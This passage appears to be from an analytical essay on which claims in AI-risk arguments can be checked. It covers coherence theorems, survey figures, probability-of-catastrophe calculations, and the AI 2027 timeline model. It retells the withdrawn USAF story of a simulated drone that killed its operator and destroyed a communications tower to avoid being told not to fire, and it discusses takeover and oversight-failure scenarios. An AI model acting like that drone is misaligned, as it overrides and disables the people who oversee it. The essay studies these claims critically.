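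Under the proof's assumptions, this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B if the agent likes B less than A. That would force the agent to act against its preferences if it liked C even less than B. But by transitivity it would then like C less than A. Everything it could get by giving up A would be worse than A, so an agent that saw this coming would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last of them.

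Not every such policy works. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should swap only for something it strictly prefers. This rule also stops the agent from ending up with A-minus. But if the second offer is A-plus, the egg with an extra dollar, the agent never gets to A-plus because it refuses to give up A for B.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a money pump in which the agent's preferences do compel it at each step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, so past offers are irrelevant. Thornley's policy violates this principle. But Gustafsson's claim is about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction that advanced systems will disregard the offers they have turned down. It is hard to see why they would if remembering those offers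 protects them from losing money.

One reader objected that an agent with this policy will come to look as if its preferences were complete. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it will refuse anything worse than the egg, so it behaves as if the album were worth at least as much as the egg. The longer such an agent operates, the more gaps in its preferences it might fill this way. The objection suggests that expected utility might still be a decent guide to the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't rescue the first premise.

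### How much depends on the definition?

Most replies to Thornley were about what counts as a coherence theorem. He defines it as a theorem according to which agents that do not act as expected-utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, called this definition "pretty weird" and offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for every move from one possible world to another, and no cycle of moves makes it pay more than it receives. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand money to move from world 3 back to world 1. Otherwise, those three moves would be a money pump.

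Thornley accepted that this is a theorem, but it shows only that the agent's preferences do not form a cycle. It also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense. But he thought a description of a theorem in ordinary English need not list every assumption, so he did not think the people Thornley quoted had made a serious error. By the end of the exchange, Shah wrote that they seemed to agree on "the object-level facts".

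Another critic, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, compared Thornley's title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. The best known of those, Kenneth Arrow's, is about procedures for turning individual preferences into a collective ranking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Arrow proved that no such procedure can satisfy a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions. One can doubt whether a good procedure has to satisfy them all, but it would be silly to conclude that the theorem does not exist.

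This complaint about the title is fair, but it is less effective against the objection itself, because someone who cited Arrow's theorem to show that every voting system is defective, whatever conditions one cares about, would also be misreporting it. If "coherence theorem" has a broader meaning, then coherence theorems exist, but the first premise still lacks support. A referee should therefore assess the premise as written and ignore the argument over the name.

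In 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem that doesn't rely on trades or money pumps. In their model, the current state of the world and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent cares only about the final state. They show that some policies can't be best for any set of values, except the trivial one in which all final states are equally good.

For example, suppose the world can be red or blue, and an agent can change the colour at any time but never does. If the world starts red, it stays red, so this policy is best only if the agent values red at least as much as blue. If the world starts blue, the policy is best only if the agent values blue at least as much as red. The policy is therefore best from both starting points only if the agent values the two equally.

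The theorem is correct, but it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that there is no uncertainty and that the agent has no memory apart from the state of the world. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The agent must also care only about what happens at the end, because otherwise one could make any policy optimal by assigning enough value to what the agent does along the way. Wentworth and Lorell also define preferences by what the agent does. An agent might leave the colour alone because it has a preferential gap between red and blue, and it would never end up with something it likes less than what it could have had. So the theorem doesn't show that such an agent is pursuing a dominated strategy.

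### Would advanced AI have complete preferences?

Readers can check that the cited theorems don't establish the first premise. But whether advanced AI systems would have complete preferences is a forecast, and this check doesn't settle it. Thornley argues that money pumps give little reason to expect complete preferences, but he doesn't show that preferences will be incomplete. When a critic asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent, powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences, Thornley replied that he was working on it. He also hopes to make use of incomplete preferences, because they might make it easier to design an agent that people can shut down.

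The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the overall argument, but for different reasons. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) he writes that he suspects the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to predict how an AI system will behave. He emphasises instead that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. An agent that breaks that axiom might pay a penny to avoid a risk of something terrible, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.0001%. This is strange, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss.

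Bales also doubts the second premise, that advanced systems will avoid being exploited. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can make their preferences circular. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In theory, someone could drain the company's money by offering it the right swaps, but they would need to know the board's preferences and control the things it wants, and would probably find ordinary fraud easier. Making preferences perfectly consistent also takes computing power that a system could use for something else. Bales concludes that the drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits. A referee could not look up whether this is right, because it is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

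The case for AI risk may need only a weaker claim than these theorems. Katja Grace defended one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), two years before Thornley's essay. For example, an assistant program might buy you a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrade it to $7 to add morning classes, then save $1 by agreeing that you will go only in the evenings. You would then pay $6 for less than you originally had for $5. If one of the program's goals is to save you money, becoming more consistent would serve that goal, and its developers also have a reason to make it more consistent. Grace thinks this pressure will tend to make systems more goal-directed, but she says nobody knows how strong it is, and humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years.

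Grace's argument needs no theorem, so Thornley's objection does not refute it. The objection might still weaken it, because Thornley's policy gives a system a way to stop wasting money without making its preferences complete. Shah had already pointed out another gap in the original argument. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises expected utility if it values making exactly those twitches. Showing that AI will be dangerous therefore requires a claim about what it will value, not just that it maximises expected utility.

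Shah thinks the theorems can't support the case for AI risk on their own, but that there are other plausible arguments for expecting AI systems to be goal-directed. Thornley agrees. The claim that any sufficiently advanced agent must maximise expected utility relied on the theorems, but the case as a whole does not. None of the six premises in Thorstad's reconstruction of Carlsmith's argument refers to expected utility.

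### "Half of AI researchers"

Surveys are easier to check than theorems, but people still misquote them. One popular claim is that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that humanity will go extinct because it can't control AI. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces the claim's spread to a talk by Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in *Time* but left out the part about control.

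The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial. That is a response rate of 17%. Three questions covered extinction or something like it:

- One asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5%. Almost half of the respondents (48%) gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero.
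- Another asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%, among 149 people.
- The third asked how likely that outcome was as a result of humans being unable to control AI. The median was 10%, among 162 people.

The popular claim uses the third question, which had the highest median. It also leaves out disempowerment, which could include futures in which everyone survives, and treats half of 162 respondents as half of all AI researchers. Anyone can confirm these errors by reading the survey. The answers to the last two questions also seem inconsistent, because AI can't be less likely to cause a disaster than to cause one in a particular way. But different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves.

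The correction also contains an error. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* gives a response rate of 4%, apparently by dividing 162 by 4,271. But most of the other respondents never saw the question, because the survey assigned questions at random to cover more topics. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, explains this and reports that in the next survey people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

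That survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. So "half" was at the top of the range, and "between two fifths and a half of those who answered" would have been accurate.

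A low response rate can bias a survey if people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts tested for this by looking separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. But selection can matter a great deal in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the second question from people at a Harvard event. Their average before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023.

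A survey result can be quoted correctly and still be a poor measure of what people believe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its questions. In a separate 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". A referee can check the questions and the answers, but not which of the two answers people believed.

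The institute itself later misdescribed a result. In *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement about its expert panel, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23%, expecting that share of the panel to disagree. After a critic pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording in its report.

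Arguments rarely depend on the 10% figure. Grace mainly uses the surveys to rebut the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and a median of 5% does that as well as 10% would. The difference matters more if someone uses the figure as an estimate of the actual risk. But AI Impacts warns that there is little reason to think these forecasts are very reliable, so correcting the quotation would not make it a good estimate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, which found that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

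### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations in the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. He said the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but its human operator sometimes told it not to fire, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

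News outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

The objection that the simulation was not a real experiment is easy to check, because the person who told the story has withdrawn it. How much this matters depends on how an argument used the story. If the story was the only evidence that trained systems attack their operators, that claim now has no support. If it illustrated why a system with a badly chosen goal might resist interference, it still works as an invented example, but the argument then depends entirely on its reasoning. Some real experiments could replace part of the story. For instance, the agent that ran to the coin's old position did learn the wrong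 goal, although it did not attack anyone.

### A footnote in AI 2027

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. Some critics have found errors in the model and code behind it, but a separate complaint from 2025 is about its references.

In the scenario, a method called iterated distillation and amplification leads to large gains in early 2027. Roughly, a system answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, and developers then train a new system to give the resulting answers directly. The scenario's sentence "Self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes before" links to the paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

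That paper tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A simple program split up the questions in place of a human. The researchers wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and left a convincing demonstration to future work. The citation is therefore not evidence of even minor successes in general intelligence, and someone who expects superintelligence next year could agree. It would be fine as a pointer to where the method came from. The scenario only links to the paper mid-sentence, so the referee would need to ask its writers which use they intended.

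This example does not establish the critic's two larger claims, that *AI 2027* repeatedly misuses its sources and that its forecast is baseless. Checking the first would require going through the sources one at a time. As for the second, the scenario assumes that by 2027 models will be "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, for the method to apply beyond mathematics and programming. The forecast needs this assumption, because without it the method would improve AI only at tasks with clear answers. But the assumption is a prediction, and no earlier paper could have shown that it was true. Removing the link would not change how well supported it is, and a critic who wants to refute it has to argue about what AI systems will be able to judge.

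## What can be checked when someone computes a probability of catastrophe?

Some authors calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They usually split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply the estimates. Anyone can check the multiplication, but most of the estimates are forecasts.

The method relies on the rule that the chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Suppose your first flight has a 20% chance of being late, and you have a 70% chance of missing your connection if it is. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The 70% is a conditional probability. If you instead used your chance of missing a connection on an ordinary day, your answer would be far too low.

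### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Carlsmith gave a probability for each of the six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The table uses Thorstad's labels for the premises.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the steps above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking (over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
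| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

A reader can check that the probabilities were multiplied correctly and that each one is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith states which earlier premises each one assumes, and his reasoning is consistent with this. For example, he writes that the chance of harmful power-seeking "goes up a lot" once one assumes that the incentives are strong and alignment is hard. If an author had multiplied unconditional probabilities for steps that depend on one another, a referee could reject the calculation without holding any view about AI.

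A reader can also check whether the steps cover every route to the outcome. Carlsmith's do not, as he acknowledges. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks some of the abilities in his first premise might seek power anyway. So if his factors are right, their product is a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes, but calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". The figure also covers only catastrophes from power-seeking systems, and only until 2070, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

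Readers can check that Carlsmith's six factors multiply to about 5%, but they can't check the factors themselves in the same way. The 65% for Possibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not discuss in the report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the 95%. He also doubts that his premises are precise enough for a prediction market. Someone who agreed with him about everything except Alignment Difficulty, and put that at 80%, would get 10% instead of 5%, and nobody could show which of them was right. By 2070 people would know whether the catastrophe had happened, but they still might not know which estimate was better, because at either 5% or 10% the most likely result is no catastrophe.

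*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues for the claim in its title but accepts that governments have to prioritise. A government that ignores these probabilities will still spend some amount on AI existential risk.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

One can also start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four ways:

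1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To get the probability of that, they multiply each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If that chance is 50% for every layer, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and at 10% it is one in ten thousand. They think optimism as extreme as the 10% figure is unreasonable, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

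The paper contains at least two errors that can be checked with a calculator. It considers a pessimist who gives each of four layers between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, and puts the resulting risk at between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. (Multiplying by 0.75 a fifth time gives 24%.) The paper also claims that the strongest optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about three, while 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. Neither error does much to weaken the paper's conclusion.

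### When the layers fail together

Each factor in this calculation is conditional on the earlier failures, so the calculation does not assume that the four layers are independent. But someone who ignores the dependence will choose the wrong factors, which can change the result substantially.

Suppose we think AI safety is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the four layers fails 90% of the time, and if it is easy, each fails 10% of the time. The chance that all four fail is 66% in the hard case and almost zero in the easy case, which averages out at 33%. Each layer taken alone has a 50% chance of failing, but multiplying the four 50% chances together gives 6%, which is too low because it treats the failures as independent. The first failure is evidence that we are in the hard case, so the second layer then has an 82% chance of failing. If the failures continue, the chance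 rises to 89% for the third layer and 90% for the fourth. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90 again gives about 33%.

Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to each survival story as "structurally independent" early in the paper, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For instance, AI systems in strategic conflict with people are harder both to align and to control.

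Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but disputes the 50% chance that oversight succeeds. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi therefore splits the 50% equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so oversight has a 25% chance of success and the risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on the research itself, which is no longer available once the cultural plateau has failed. Splitting the 50% equally among the three kinds raises the risk to 10.4%.

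This critique has checkable faults too. Grossi calls the rise from 6.25% to 9.375% "roughly a 33% increase", but it is 50%. More seriously, the critique's probabilities are inconsistent. Grossi assumes that the first kind of oversight is certain to work if AI is aligned and cannot work otherwise. If alignment has a 50% chance, that kind of oversight should also have a 50% chance of working, but the calculation uses 25%.

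Even without this conflict, the critique would not show that 50% is wrong. In the original calculation, 50% was already the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so a careful forecaster would have left out the methods that need aligned AI. Grossi claims that someone who knew nothing else should not choose 50%. That claim relies on the principle of indifference, which Grossi acknowledges is controversial, and the probability it gives depends on how many kinds of oversight are listed.

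Grossi also points out that trying one layer can weaken another. If governments attempt a ban and fail, research may lose its funding in the meantime, and people may understand the eventual system less well than if no ban had been tried. A forecaster could account for this by raising the chance that oversight fails after a failed ban, but a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the forecaster did so.

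### Two bounds

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, observes that Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because its steps may miss some routes to it. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it may miss some ways of surviving. Dung suggests combining the two methods, and describes a survival story missing from the list, in which many superhuman systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest.

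In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They are happy to add Dung's story as a fifth. They compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but the friend probably won't stay away for a reason that isn't on it.

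But people have been to many parties, and nobody has experience of extremely powerful AI. Grossi considers adding a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%, which is below 5%. If it instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. We can establish by logic that leaving out survival stories makes the estimate too high, but not by how much.

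The published figures also cover different outcomes and periods, so they are not bounds on a single quantity. Carlsmith estimates the probability that humanity loses power by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and do not count it as destruction if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal autonomy. Anyone combining the two methods must first apply them to the same outcome and period, and a referee can check whether they have.

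### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

Suppose the right probability for each of six steps is 90%, so that their product is 53%. A cautious forecaster might give each step 70%, which may not look particularly sceptical for any one step, but the product would then be only 12%. More steps would lower it further.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination in 2016. *The multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's suspicion that Silver estimated the probabilities of the later stages from what he believed at the start. If Trump had already won the early contests, that would have been evidence that he was stronger than Silver thought, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities. Yudkowsky adds that people who know they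 should make this adjustment still tend to adjust too little.

Reluctance to sound overconfident makes the problem worse. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016. This implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the market, 90% might have sounded overconfident. A sceptic who wants a low number can exploit this reluctance by listing more stages.

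One can reply that the multiplication rule holds for any number of steps, and that some events do require many things to happen. If the factors are right, splitting the claim into steps doesn't change the result. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* anticipates the objection and adds that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to go wrong. In an appendix, Carlsmith also restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well instead of badly, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

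A believer can overstate the risk by listing many routes to catastrophe, just as a sceptic can understate it by listing many obstacles. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the believer's error. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a modest 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the answer should have been just under 10%.

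A referee can check whether an author used unconditional probabilities, treated an optional step as necessary, or gave a direct estimate that contradicts the product. Any of these would support part of the multiple-stage charge. The rest of the charge is that the probabilities given to the steps are too low, and the number of steps doesn't prove that. For six steps to multiply to 50%, their probabilities have to average about 89%, and whether that is overconfident depends on what the steps are.

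### Which average should a forecaster report?

A single number for each step hides how unsure people are about it. Bates's prize-winning contest entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, uses ranges instead. Bates combined survey answers to questions like Carlsmith's into many "synthetic" forecasts. A few were very high, but most were low. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best estimate.

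The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by multiplying the odds from n forecasts, taking the nth root and converting the result back into a probability. For odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%. The ordinary mean of the same three forecasts is 3.4%, because the highest one counts for much more. The ordinary mean of Bates's synthetic forecasts was 9.65%, six times the 1.6% figure.

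In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader called Ross argued that people should use the ordinary mean when making decisions. In one of his examples, you think your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The ordinary mean is 25%, at which the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, at which the bet would lose money on average. (Ross gave 9.85%, apparently because he forgot to convert the odds back into a probability.) Anyone can simulate thousands of these bets, picking 1% or 49% at random each time, and see that they make money.

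The objection can therefore be checked if the spread represents one person's uncertainty about which risk we face. The rules of probability then require the ordinary mean, which is found by weighting the risk in each possible world by the chance that we live in that world and adding the results. Bates's phrase about the world we probably live in suggests this reading. On that reading, the probability to use for a bet is 9.65%, and believers and sceptics should both accept the correction.

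But if the spread represents disagreement among several forecasters, there is no agreed rule for combining their estimates. Some commenters defended the geometric mean of odds as a sensible default, while others had objected to it in an earlier discussion. Bates saw the geometric and ordinary means as partial summaries of the full spread, and had only a weak preference for the geometric one. Ross suggested using the geometric mean to pool the forecasters' answers to each question, and the ordinary mean once the steps had been combined. A referee could enforce either rule if the parties had agreed on it beforehand, but would be checking only the averaging, not the survey answers.

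Bates thought the choice of average mattered less than the spread, because a decision based on an average can suit none of the actual possibilities. If most of the risk lies in a minority of possible worlds, for example, it may be worth the effort to find out whether we live in one of them.

However, the same overall risk can be spread across possible worlds in many ways. Ross imagined drawing a ball from a series of urns, with a 10% chance that it is dangerous. One can describe this as an even chance of facing a 1% or a 19% risk, or as a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk. Both descriptions average 10%, but the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% only on the second. So a referee can confirm that most of Bates's synthetic forecasts fall below 3%, but how reassuring that is depends on why the possible worlds were divided that way.

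## What can be checked in a forecasting model?

A forecasting model turns assumptions about the present and about the pace of change into a date or a probability. If the forecasters publish their code, an outsider can run it, change the inputs and look for mistakes, though nobody can check the date in advance. Critics did this with the model behind *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. The forecasters had offered to pay people who found errors. They paid two critics and later calculated how much the corrections changed the result.

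### The scenario and the offers

In the scenario, an American company builds an AI system in March 2027 that can do all its programming, and uses it to speed up its research. Superintelligence follows within the year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone.

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their medians (the dates they thought it was as likely to happen before as after) were later because they also gave some weight to dates decades away. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also says that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives readers something definite to think through. Because the authors' medians were later than 2027, it is a mistake to cite the story as their central estimate,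 but the later medians do not refute the story.

The nonprofit that published the scenario made readers four offers, which AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists:

- $100 for finding an error in the work.
- At least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, so that they would have written a substantially different scenario.
- A bet, for a reader who disagrees with them about a forecast.
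- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

The $100 offer is a bounty for finding errors. A critic earns the $250 by changing the authors' minds, which no outsider can verify. A bet can be settled without persuading anyone, but it pays only once the outcome is known. The $2,500 depends on what the people paying it consider high quality.

### How the model reaches a date

The forecasting model starts from the time horizon. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, it was 15 minutes.

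Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, try to predict when a company will have a "superhuman coder". Roughly, this is a system that does the programming involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Their simpler method has six steps:

1. Start with a time horizon of 15 minutes.
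2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
3. Estimate how long the horizon takes to double. They chose 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024.
4. Decide whether the doublings will keep the same pace, speed up or slow down.
5. Add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and allow for companies having better models than they have released.
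6. Shorten the result to reflect the help that AI itself will give to AI research.

A program repeats this many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges that the forecasters chose. Some of these ranges are very wide, such as Lifland's for step 2, which runs from one month to 1,200 years. In April 2025 the method gave both forecasters a median in 2027, with 80% ranges that ended in 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic.

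The forecast also used a more complicated method, which starts from a test of AI research skills and adds the time needed to get from passing it to doing the real job. This gave medians of 2028 and 2027. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own estimates into the same method and got 2032.

### A curve that becomes infinite

Step 4 caused most of the argument. Lifland put the chance of "superexponential" growth, meaning growth faster than exponential, at 45%, and Jurkovic put it at 40%. Many curves fit that description. In the one they used, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6.

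Write T₀ for the length of the first doubling and α for the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on. To add up the first n of them, multiply the sum by (1 − α) and subtract the result from the original sum. Everything cancels except T₀ − T₀(1 − α)ⁿ, and this equals α times the sum. The total time is therefore

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

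As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T₀/α. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months needed at a constant pace | Months needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
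| 2 | 1 hour | 9 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 131 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | about 134,000 years of work | 135 | 43.1 |

The row for ten doublings is close to Jurkovic's threshold, since a month and a half of work is about 250 hours. The curve reaches ten doublings after 29 months, while exponential growth would take 45 months. These figures leave out step 6, which makes the dates earlier still.

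The starting horizon does not appear in T₀/α. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the horizon could start at a nanosecond and still reach infinity on the same date. A Reddit user had tried something similar with the program itself, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

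The forecasters accept the algebra but reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the pace depends on how capable the systems already are. About 36 doublings separate 15 nanoseconds from 15 minutes. If each was 10% shorter than the last, the first would have taken about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite about 163 years after it stood at 15 nanoseconds. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the test exposed a fault in the model, but adds that the fault did not affect the published forecast, which always started from 15 minutes.

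The limit is much more sensitive to α. If each doubling is 8% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the limit rises from 45 months to 56, and at 5% it rises to 90. The original program used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, although nobody had measured this number. Lifland let it vary in an update the following month.

### What the critic found

titotal's critique is nearly as long as the document it criticises and contains objections of very different kinds. The table lists the main ones. "Conceded" means that the forecasters agreed with the objection, and "corrected" that they changed the graph, text or code.

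| Objection | How to check it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A graph shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 | Look up METR's figure | Corrected |
| A graph of 50% time horizons has the label "80%" | Compare the label with the data | Corrected |
| The curve on the scenario's website did not come from the model | Search the code for it and compare it with real runs | Conceded and corrected |
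| Shorter delays before release are evidence of slower growth, not faster | Work through an example with dates | Conceded; argument removed |
| A curve fitted to test scores never entered the simulation | Read the code | Wording corrected; whether it misled readers is disputed |
| The write-up left out the numbers used in place of that curve | Read the write-up | Withdrawn by titotal |
| The simulation exaggerates how much AI speeds up research | Run it backwards | Conceded and corrected |
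| The superexponential curve has no good justification | No agreed procedure | Disputed |
| Nobody should base decisions on a model like this | No agreed procedure | Disputed |

The objection about release delays is a small example of a checkable step in an argument. The forecasters noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model. According to one rumour, GPT-4 was released seven months after it was finished, whereas Grok 3 was released after about one month. They took the shorter delays as a further reason to expect superexponential growth.

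Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it seven months later, in August. It finishes the next model two years after the first and releases it a month later, in February. The models are finished 24 months apart but released only 18 months apart, so release dates make recent progress look faster than it was. Mowshowitz, who defends much of the forecast, thinks titotal was right about this. The forecasters deleted the argument but kept the curve because they had other reasons for it.

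### Running the simulation backwards

The error with the largest known effect was in step 6. The program multiplies the speed of AI research by a number that represents how much AI helps, where 1 means no help. Lifland's median estimates for this multiplier were about 1.1 for early 2025 and 8.5 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, and the program had to fill in the values between them.

The program raised the multiplier, which measures how many times faster research goes with AI than without it, by the same proportion at each step from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier was therefore √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1. That part rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway it is √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87.

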